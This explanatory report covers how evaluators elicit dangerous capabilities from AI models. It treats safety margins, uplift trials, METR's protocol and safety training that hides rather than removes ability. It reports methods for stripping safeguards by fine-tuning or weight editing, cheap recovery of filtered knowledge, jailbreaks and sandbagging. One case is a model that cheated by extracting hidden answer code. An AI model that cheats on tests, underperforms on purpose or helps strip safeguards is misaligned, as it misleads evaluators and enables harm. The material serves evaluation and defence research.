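### Safety margins and dated forecasts

Since testers cannot establish the most a model could do, a developer can set its warning threshold well below the level of capability it fears. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks included such a buffer. They relied on models showing weaker, related abilities some time before the dangerous ones, so that tests would give a warning. A breakthrough in elicitation could defeat the buffer by improving both kinds of ability at once.

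The size of the margin depends on how much elicitation is likely to improve, so the developer needs a forecast. In a later online discussion, one participant proposed forecasting the range of results that a motivated group could get from a model with a given budget by a given date, such as $1 million in four years. If the upper end of a 95% range crossed the danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. Testers would record the money, labour and computing power they had used, then estimate what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much would achieve, allowing for better methods.

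The invented model can show how to write such a forecast. Suppose the testers spent $100,000 to reach 45%. Suppose also that, on older models, each tenfold increase in effective effort added 0.41 to the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and that two years of better methods make each dollar go ten times as far. An attacker who spends $1 million in two years' time then has 100 times the testers' effective effort, which is two tenfold steps:

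ln(0.45 / 0.55) + 2 × 0.41 = −0.20 + 0.82 = 0.62.

Log-odds of 0.62 correspond to a success rate of 65%. If past forecasts of this kind had errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds, the 95th percentile is 0.62 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 1.61, which corresponds to 83%. The developer could then write, "If a group spends $1 million on these weights by December 2028, our median estimate is that it will solve 65% of the tasks, with a 5% chance that it will solve more than 83%." Based on the same figures, the chance of crossing the 50% threshold is about 85%.

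The developer can also work backwards to find the safety margin. For the 95th percentile to stay below 50%, today's fine-tuned score would have to be under about 14%, which means at most five of the 40 tasks. If the standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the limit would be about 6%, or two tasks. Uncertainty about future elicitation can therefore matter as much as the expected improvement.

Nobody has shown that elicitation is regular enough for this. Another participant described two possibilities. In one, better scaffolds bring diminishing returns, and a new one rarely doubles the performance of an already thoroughly tested model. In the other, a new method sometimes makes one model ten times better and does nothing for the next. The participant thought the first more likely but said nobody knew and more data would settle it. Evaluators could start by rerunning old models with new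 tools and checking how often the results fell within the ranges they had predicted.

No model could come with a strict guarantee that nobody can draw out dangerous behaviour unless the guarantee limits the attacker's budget, because someone with enough money and data could overwrite all the weights and train a dangerous model in their place. Even with that limit, the guarantee would have to cover every method that people might invent within the budget. Testing can't provide this, because every test uses a method that already exists. Evaluators would need to understand the network well enough to prove that no affordable change could produce the dangerous behaviour, and that may require something close to a complete science of how these models work.

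### What a release adds to what people already have

A developer that allows for every possible improvement may be able to publish almost nothing. In the example with the larger uncertainty, solving three of 40 tasks would be enough to block a release. That looks excessive if anyone can already download a model that solves 20. Blocking the release would deprive the public of a useful model while barely hindering attackers. Defenders of open release can therefore reasonably ask evaluators to measure marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

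Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, develop a measure of this kind. They argue that red-team exercises usually end when the model produces something harmful, and so leave open whether a person could have done as well without it. They want uplift trials to include a third condition, in which the model works alone. Their main measure is the uplift ratio

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

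A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If nobody can do the task without the model but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

In their design, the people without the model have search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI. The argument for open release usually depends on a comparison with people who already have the best free model, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of novices complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task using a search engine, 16% using the best model they can already download, and 20% using a new one. The new model's uplift ratio is only 1.25 over the existing free model but 5 over the search engine, and Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might raise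 a safety concern.

The second comparison is fair only if the existing model is available on the same terms. A hosted model with similar abilities doesn't count, because its developer can still withdraw it.

Marginal risk also weakens the stolen-weights argument. By the time North Korea's two-year-old copy becomes dangerous, anyone may be able to download a better model, and the new elicitation methods will probably work on that too. A forecast for the stolen model alone would then overstate what the theft added. Evaluators would also have to forecast what the free models could do, and count the theft as harmful for as long as the stolen copy stayed ahead of them.

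The reply is that every release also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose seven developers publish models in turn, and each model raises the novices' success rate by a quarter of its previous value. The rate goes from 4% to about 19%. Each developer can correctly say that its own release added little, but together they have made success nearly five times as likely, and none of them can undo the increase. Free models in 2028 will also be better partly because developers in 2026 and 2027 decided that publishing their own models would add little.

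Measuring every model against a search engine would show the total rise, but it would be a poor guide for the seventh developer, which would prevent only a small part of the harm by withholding its model. Marginal risk is the better measure for a single developer that cannot influence the others, provided that it includes the effect on what others publish next. A regulator that sets one rule for all seven controls the whole rise from 4% to 19%, so it should measure from the start of the series.

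Small steps are also very hard to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, telling 20% from 4% takes about 100 people in each group, but telling 20% from 16% takes about 2,400, far more than the 153 who took part in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Vaccaro and colleagues also want anyone who claims that a model makes no difference to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. A small trial that finds no significant difference between a new model and the existing free ones does not meet that standard.

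## The case for measuring what current tools can elicit

Later tools are much less of a worry if a developer can withdraw its model. A company deciding whether to offer a hosted service in 2026 has little need to consider what people might get out of the same weights in 2028, because it can monitor how customers use the model, retest it and switch it off. The service may not even exist by 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

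The developer needs to know what users can get from its model now. If it withheld every model with a worrying forecast of what tools could draw out in two years, customers would lose two years of use, and the developer would prevent very little harm that it couldn't prevent later by closing the service.

The argument fails if the weights leak or nobody reruns the tests. It also assumes that a company will withdraw a model that is earning it a lot of money, which no evaluation can establish.

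### Safeguards count, but on their own test

Refusals and filters protect a hosted service, but a developer that tests only the deployed version can't tell a weak model from a strong one that declines to answer. In the invented example, the deployed model solves 2 of 40 cyber tasks and the helpful-only version solves 12. If the helpful-only version of the next model solves 24, which is above the danger threshold of 20, while the deployed version still solves 2, testers who looked only at the deployed version would see no change. But the service's safety would now depend on the safeguards alone, where before the model's limited ability was also a reason to think it safe.

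For this reason, METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous capabilities separates measuring capability from choosing precautions. Evaluators score what the model can do and don't lower the score because it refuses. The developer then decides which precautions that score calls for, and can count refusals at that stage if they hold up against people trying to get around them.

The strength of this case depends on whether attackers have to discover a jailbreak or can copy one. If account monitoring has a 5% chance of catching an attacker in each session, independently of the others, someone who needs 60 sessions to find a working jailbreak has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of losing the account first. Once someone finds a jailbreak and posts it online, the next attacker needs only one session and has a 5% chance of getting caught. If a red team reports only how long it took to break the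 safeguards, its result therefore applies only to attackers who have to find their own jailbreak.

### Who the test team stands in for

In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Clymer gives the most careful version of the argument for testing a hosted model. Clymer begins with a deployment in which the model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same. In that case, a red team can stand in for the attackers if it is at least as skilled and well resourced as they are.

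Real deployments change because people keep inventing better prompts and scaffolds. Clymer proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. The developer tests under conditions at least as favourable to an attacker as today's, waits, and tests again under the new conditions. When someone in the language-model community publishes a better scaffold, the red team can read about it as easily as a lone terrorist can, so it stays ahead of the terrorist without having to outdo the whole community.

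The weak point is the time between tests. Let s be the latest score, g the fastest monthly rise that the developer thinks plausible, Δ the number of months until the next test, and r the number of months it takes to run that test and act on the result. The service stays below a danger threshold d if

s + g(Δ + r) < d.

The helpful-only model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%. If better tools could add 2 points a month, and the developer tests every three months and needs one month to respond, the score could reach 38% before anyone acted on the next result. The developer can leave the service open for now, and should restrict it once a test gives 42% or more. If it tested monthly, it could wait until 46%. But on either schedule, a new scaffold that added 25 points in a week would put the service over the threshold until the next test, so the developer also needs to watch for new methods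 and test early when one appears.

Clymer's comparison works best for attackers who are few, poor and not especially skilled. It is much less reassuring if the attacker is a government whose own researchers may have unpublished methods. The red team also needs the same access as the attackers, including fine-tuning where the service offers it.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to make this comparison more explicit. It distinguishes attackers by their technical skill at elicitation, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. Someone with a laptop and a subscription could ask for several answers and pick the best, but only if they can recognise it. Running many copies of the model that criticise one another's work takes more money and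 some programming. A single score for "what users can get" hides these differences, and a developer may care a great deal whether anyone can get the dangerous result or only a well-funded team of specialists can.

Under the institute's checklist, researchers also choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model. They look for egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI admits that elicitation is partly a craft, and treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

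### From hand corrections to a procedure

METR's own procedure grew out of its earlier tests. In early 2023 the group was still a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, and was testing GPT-4 before its release. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described the question as whether people could get a model, including by fine-tuning it, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The testers would write a little code that let the model run commands and read the results, then put the model in a realistic setting, such as a server where it found some access keys.

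The threat was a model acting on its own, but the test measured what people could get the model to do. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, so they corrected by hand the failures they expected somebody to fix soon. Their expectation was reasonable, but it relied on their judgement about which mistakes would be easy to fix. METR said that in this early period it had not yet completed an evaluation of any model that it would consider authoritative.

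METR's 2024 guidelines replace much of this guesswork with rules. The rules are meant to let evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further work would get out of a model, without doing all of it.

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation. This means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and giving it at least a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator uses the best-performing one. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at simple things, such as keeping to a required format, probably needs more elicitation.

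The evaluator next experiments freely on a set of tasks called the development set, reading the failed runs, finding the most common causes and trying to remove them. This stage can end when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major kind of failure or dealt with the top five causes and is seeing new ones appear. The evaluator then runs the model on a separate test set and sorts the remaining failures.

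| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly every task | A refusal; a bug that cuts off the instructions; an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea; losing track of earlier information | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to improve such cases on the development set |
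| Tradeoff: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do damage on others | Checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

Ethical refusals go in the first row because the same small fix should work whatever the task. They are also easy to recognise, since an attentive person with no knowledge of hacking can see that a model has declined to hack something. The error they cause always goes in the same direction. Mistakes in reasoning may take an expert to spot, and they don't all go in one direction.

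In an invented example of this sorting, a model is asked to read a protected file on a practice server and replies that it can't help anyone break into a computer. The evaluator classes this refusal as spurious and reruns the task with a helpful-only version. This time the model reaches a login page, but its browsing tool fails to display part of it. METR classes this as a tradeoff, though it looks like a bug, because special code for one odd page would help with few other tasks. The evaluator pastes in the missing text and lets the run continue. The model then finds a flaw in the server but misunderstands how the server signs its login tokens, and it tries variations on the same mistaken idea until it runs out of budget. The evaluator sees no simple fix, so the run counts as a real failure.

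If the evaluator had used the option to count the first refusal as a success, the same task would have been recorded as solved. Missing knowledge can also be either a spurious problem or a real one. It is spurious when a model doesn't know how its own tools work, because a paragraph explaining them in every prompt would fix it, and real when the model lacks a fact about this particular server.

The test set has to be separate from the tasks used to choose the prompt, because evaluators who try many prompts and keep the best will select partly for luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 30%. If each is tried on 40 tasks, the standard error of its measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 43%. On new tasks, the prompt that scored highest will average 30%.

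Under METR's protocol, the computing budget for each task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour needs a budget of at least $1,600. Because scores can vary a lot between identical runs, the protocol also calls for caution when an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that a model is under a threshold but the confidence interval still includes the threshold. The evaluator should then run all the tasks again or treat the model as over it. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a result will fall under the threshold by chance, and the evaluator has to correct for that.

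The protocol also turns the success rates into one number. METR groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person: 1 to 4 minutes for level 0, 4 to 16 for level 1, 16 to 64 for level 2, and so on, with each boundary four times the last. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get L, and the score in hours is

H = 4ᴸ / 60.

A model that solves everything in the first three levels and nothing above them has L = 3 and a score of 64 minutes. In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then zero, which gives L = 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. METR thought it unlikely that a model scoring under an hour would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. It deliberately set this threshold low to be cautious, and by 2026 leading models were well past an hour on the closely related measure METR uses now.

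### Warning signs and the final declaration

METR lists patterns that should make an evaluator suspicious. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or a lucky guess may be enough for a high score. Success should fall as tasks get harder. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a few successes on extremely hard tasks suggest that the model can succeed by guessing. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluator has tuned the model too closely to the development tasks.

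Some of the rules exist because a developer that tests its own model may prefer a low score. An evaluator can discard a run spoiled by a bug, but METR treats a drop in the total score after such decisions as evidence of gaming. A third party should be able to read the transcripts of the failed runs and confirm that the evaluator classified each failure correctly. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a model trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should give that model the same score as the original model.

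At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. Ideally, a second team later tries to raise it, and someone compares the projections with what the model turned out to do.

These rules were a proposal, and METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It said that it had not yet run a full evaluation by the rules, and that no experiment had confirmed that spurious, real and tradeoff failures are natural groups or respond to further work as it expected. METR had also meant to publish the score that a reference model such as GPT-4 should get, so that other evaluators could check their work, but it needed to do a trial run first. The borderline cases matter most, because if the real failures turned out to be nearly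 as easy to fix as the spurious ones, the final score could be far too low.

### What METR does now

METR still regularly uses parts of the procedure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times. They check whether the model had enough budget, and several people review any run that a program or a colleague has flagged as cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The result is the model's 50% time horizon. METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The account mentions adjusting the scaffold but not fine-tuning the model, so in this respect the routine is less extensive than the one METR recommended in 2024.

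The choice of scaffold still makes a modest difference. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which AISI developed, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with Inspect, though the difference disappeared on an enlarged set of tasks.

Refusals are now less of an obstacle for METR, at least when developers cooperate. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, to test before release (METR, 2026). The main difficulty was that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

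METR normally counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

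Cheating has roughly the opposite effect of refusal, because it can give a model credit for an ability it lacks. How evaluators count it should depend on the harm they are assessing. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. But a model that finds and exploits bugs in its surroundings without being asked might be very useful to a criminal who wants to break into computers. In a milder case at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro solved a cyber challenge by an easier route than the designers intended. Experts there judged that the model could probably have managed the harder route too, and the company counted the run as a success.

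METR also depends on developers for some of its information about elicitation. Its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max combined OpenAI's statements about how the company had elicited the model's abilities with METR's own results and an aggressive extrapolation of the trend over the next six months. An outside team with two weeks and a standard scaffold can't easily check whether the developer's engineers know how to get more out of the model.

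### Whether the tests need to come before release

Most testing of this kind happens shortly before a launch. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks people overrate it as a defence against catastrophe. He argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, that companies want to release a model as soon as they have it, so everyone wants to finish quickly when a test holds up the launch. Evaluators could do better work with more time. METR had this problem with OpenAI's o1, when ten days were not enough to clear up the model's spurious failures, and the testers couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what it could do.

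Shah also thinks the delay brings little benefit. Capabilities have improved fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so a company with a safety buffer can rely on test results from last month or from the previous model, as Google DeepMind has done since it first published its safety framework.

METR's figures give an idea of how large the buffer has to be. From 2024 until its January 2026 update, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 89 days. At that rate, the newest model's time horizon is about 1.3 times that of a model from one month ago, twice that of one from three months ago, and four times that of one from six months ago. A buffer of a factor of four would therefore cover a six-month-old test if the trend held. But the buffer is only as reliable as the underlying measurement, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about how to count cheating changed the result by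 a factor of more than 20.

Shah also argues that a misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it has more permissions, than outside, and that testing before a public launch comes too late to prevent this. METR agrees at least that such testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, as it argued in a January 2025 post. It later began a pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR still tests models before release, and published such an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

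Shah makes an exception for what a model is inclined to do, because small changes late in training can alter this a good deal. Google DeepMind therefore checks before every launch whether a model will, for instance, incite violence. The same reasoning probably applies to refusals. If so, the developer of a hosted service can measure capability every few months, with a buffer and without a deadline, but has to attack the safeguards of each new version before customers get it.

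None of this answers the objection that the public will try far more approaches than any test team. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important routes to harm or draw out too little of what a model can do. METR partly concedes this in its guidelines, noting that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no approach that would predictably work.

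Some evidence indicates that the public's advantage is smaller than this suggests. Before GPT-4 came out, Barnes and colleagues forecast how quickly outsiders would overtake the team's own elicitation or get the model to do things the team had thought impossible. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the surprises had been at the low end of what the team expected, even though GPT-4 kept improving with further training by OpenAI. This evidence covers only one model, from a time when far fewer people were building agents. Barnes also said that nobody had a systematic way to be confident that no untried trick would work really well.

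Defenders of the measure can answer that people who find a new method often publish it, and that the developer of a hosted service can then respond. How much that helps depends on the kind of harm. A cyberattack that needs hundreds of requests over several weeks stops when the developer closes the account. But a user who has obtained instructions for making a pathogen can keep them even after the developer has fixed the jailbreak and shut down the model. For that kind of harm, offering a hosted model is partly irreversible, as publishing its weights would be, so the developer needs a larger safety margin than retesting alone would justify.

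## Does safety training remove a dangerous capability or only hide it?

Safety training usually lowers a model's score on dangerous tasks, but the lower score doesn't show whether the training removed the ability or only taught the model to refuse. If the model only learned to refuse, anyone who can undo the refusals, such as someone who steals the model's weights, can still use the ability. Ordinary safety training mostly seems to teach refusal. Developers can do better by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but in the models researchers have tested so far, someone with the weights and the missing material could restore the knowledge for less than $100.

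### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and the model gets no credit. It may have refused, given sound general advice about laboratory technique without mentioning the mistake, or made a weak attempt by naming the first plausible fault and stopping there. Or it may not know enough biology.

| Cause | How an evaluator can check | What it implies if the model were trying | What it implies after release | What it implies for a hosted service today |
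|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Read the reply; rerun with a helpful-only version | Very little about ability | The new owner can probably remove it | Protection, if it survives jailbreaks |
| Partial or cautious answer | Have an expert list what a full answer needs; rerun with a helpful-only version | Very little about ability | The new owner can probably remove the caution | Protection, if follow-up questions don't bring out the rest |
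| Weak effort | Compare with harmless tasks of similar difficulty; look for unused budget; fine-tune on good attempts | The score may be far too low | Better elicitation will probably raise the score | Protection only until users find a better prompt or scaffold |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the missing facts and see whether the model succeeds | A real limit, unless the model can look the facts up | An obstacle worth what it costs to supply the knowledge | A real limit, unless the user or a search tool supplies the facts |

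Weak effort and missing knowledge are the hardest to separate, because both produce wrong answers. If the model succeeds once the evaluator puts the missing facts in the prompt, it probably lacked them. If it still fails, the cause is more likely skill or effort. Weak effort can come from poor tools, from training that makes the model reluctant without making it refuse, or from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which requires separate tests.

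On multiple-choice questions, evaluators can get past a refusal without changing the model. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives 90% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 6% to B, 2% to A, and 1% each to C and D. The evaluator ignores the refusal and records B, the most probable of the four answers. If the model scores no better across many questions than the 25% expected from guessing, it probably lacks the knowledge. This method doesn't work for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of commands, because there is no short list of answers to compare.

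For longer tasks, evaluators can at least check whether refusals are affecting the score. British and American government testers did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. The testers separately found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. Refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the score of zero, and the remaining explanations are weak effort and a real lack of skill or knowledge. Kimi K3 could do some of this work, since NIST, the American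 standards agency, scored it at 32% on the wider benchmark, ahead of the best open-weight model of June 2026.

### Which version to test

The critic who wanted Google DeepMind to test base models in 2024 explained the worry with an analogy to a chess program. Its trainers reward it for making them work hard to win and punish it whenever it beats them. The finished program never wins, so someone who knows only its results would conclude that it can't.

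The chess program may still be able to win but have stopped showing it. In that case, testing the base model, the version from before this training, would reveal the ability. But losing narrowly to a strong opponent also takes skill, so the training may have made the program better at chess while hiding the improvement. Testing the base model can't reveal skill gained later, and the critic offered no remedy.

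Another participant replied that the analogy doesn't fit the abilities that companies sell. Developers want their models to be good at software engineering, so training them for it is more like rewarding the chess program for winning. This participant agreed that safety training might make a model refuse or not try hard at tasks involving weapons and cybercrime, but expected a small amount of fine-tuning to reverse these effects.

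The more practical objection was that base models are bad at long tasks. In METR's experiment on training after pretraining, the GPT-4 base model did poorly even though, as the participant recalled, the prompts included a good number of worked examples. A company that tested only the base model could get a reassuringly low score just because the model hadn't been trained to act as an agent. The participant recommended testing a helpful-only model instead. The critic agreed that such a model would score higher, possibly much higher, but was "a bit worried" about training one at all.

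Testing a helpful-only model addresses most of the critic's concern. But if the developer trains that model from the base model, separately from the deployed one, it won't have any skill that safety training strengthened. To find such a skill, evaluators have to start from the deployed model and train it to stop refusing.

Base models can still show abilities that chat models don't. A commenter pointed out that most chess games in the training data are in standard notation, so a model may play better when it continues a game record than when it chats about moves. Anecdotes also suggest that the GPT-4 base model could recognise who was writing. When the technologist Eric Drexler used it as a writing assistant, a character it was playing insisted that the text was by Drexler. A programmer gave it two paragraphs of a draft blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts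 that contained her name. A model that can identify people from their prose could be useful for fraud, and a chat model may decline to guess even when it could guess correctly. These anecdotes are a reason to explore base models for unexpected abilities, but they don't make the base model a good measure of how well a model can carry out a cyberattack.

Base models also refuse some harmful requests. In 2024 researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and to the chat model built on each. The chat models refused 90% on average, and the base models refused 48%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. LLaMA 1, one of the three base models, refused about half the harmful instructions even though it learned almost entirely from text that predates ChatGPT. This counts against the explanation that base models learned to refuse from ChatGPT refusals posted online.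 LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers artificially strengthened its tendency to refuse, it often said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, a model whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, again often by claiming incompetence. An evaluator who uses the base model's score to measure ability without safety training could therefore mistake refusal for inability, as could one who tests only the deployed model.

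### What remains when the refusals are gone

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous ability refusals hid in open-weight models. They tested five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The companies had trained all of these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

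Their method scores knowledge and willingness separately. To measure knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of A, B, C and D in case one did. To measure willingness they had a language model write 1,111 openly dangerous questions, and used an automated grader to decide whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the two results:

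effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the difference between a model's test results before and after its safeguards are removed, either by brief fine-tuning or by editing its weights without any training.

The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests, from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the altered ones. If effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% would take the largest model from about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) to about 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95).

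Larger models had larger safety gaps. With safeguards in place, most Llama models scored below 0.05, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more often. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and complied more often even with its safeguards. Without safeguards, scores rose steadily with model size. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the model with 1 billion parameters and the one with 405 billion.

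This is fairly strong evidence that conventional safety training hides knowledge rather than removing it. It also fits Harding and Sharadin's prediction that such training mostly changes how often a model tries. The exact figures are less certain. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. WMDP is also easy to game. Other researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% is much weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. If that model knows less than its score implies, the gap may grow even faster with size than the raw scores suggest.

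How the evaluator removes the safeguards also matters. The fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the gap shrank as models got larger. The edited models' answers were barely worse. A clumsy removal can therefore make a model look less capable than it would be if someone removed the safeguards more carefully. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal the damage from fine-tuning.

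### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer that wants to keep the knowledge itself out of a model can filter it from the text before pretraining. It can also try "unlearning", further training meant to erase a topic the model has already learned. Some researchers have tried confining a topic to a small group of parameters, so that a developer can delete those parameters before release and keep the full version for trusted users.

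O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main pretraining documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer.

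O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with circuit-broken versions of an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Both kinds of model had low biology scores at first. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models did not improve.

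That result distinguishes hiding from removal more clearly than any other here. The Wikipedia text almost certainly didn't teach the circuit-broken models the missing biology, because the filtered models were trained on the same text and learned none of it. The circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge. Other unlearning methods have done no better, and attackers can usually undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

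O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the capability in the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the older defences.

Ten thousand steps is much less protection than it sounds, because a run of that length takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50 of computing, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. This assumes that the attacker has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which some attackers don't.

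An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed, though a person with the same tool could also read the abstract directly. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and circuit breaking and filtering together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

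Filtering training data may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models needed roughly 7,000 times as much training compute to do equally well on medical text (a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown").

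Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Both versions got better at predicting the effects of mutations as the models grew. The models trained without viral proteins improved as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones.

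The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. Recovery cost more in larger models, but even for a model with 3 billion parameters it took only 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79.

The recovery took less than half of 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but that still amounts to roughly a billion tokens of viral sequences, assuming about six operations per parameter per token. In the earlier debate about what counts as a capability, one proposal set the limit at 1,000 demonstrations. These models needed far more, so fine-tuning taught them something new rather than uncovering knowledge they already had.

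Filtering therefore has a different value for each of the three questions. A filtered model acting on its own lacks the knowledge, unless it can look it up or train itself. For a hosted service without fine-tuning or search, the filter protects against anyone who can't supply the missing facts. Once the weights are public, it protects only until someone with the right data spends about the price of a restaurant dinner to restore the knowledge. That price comes from small models and may not apply to one with trillions of parameters. But restoring a large model would have to cost enormously more before the price deterred a government.

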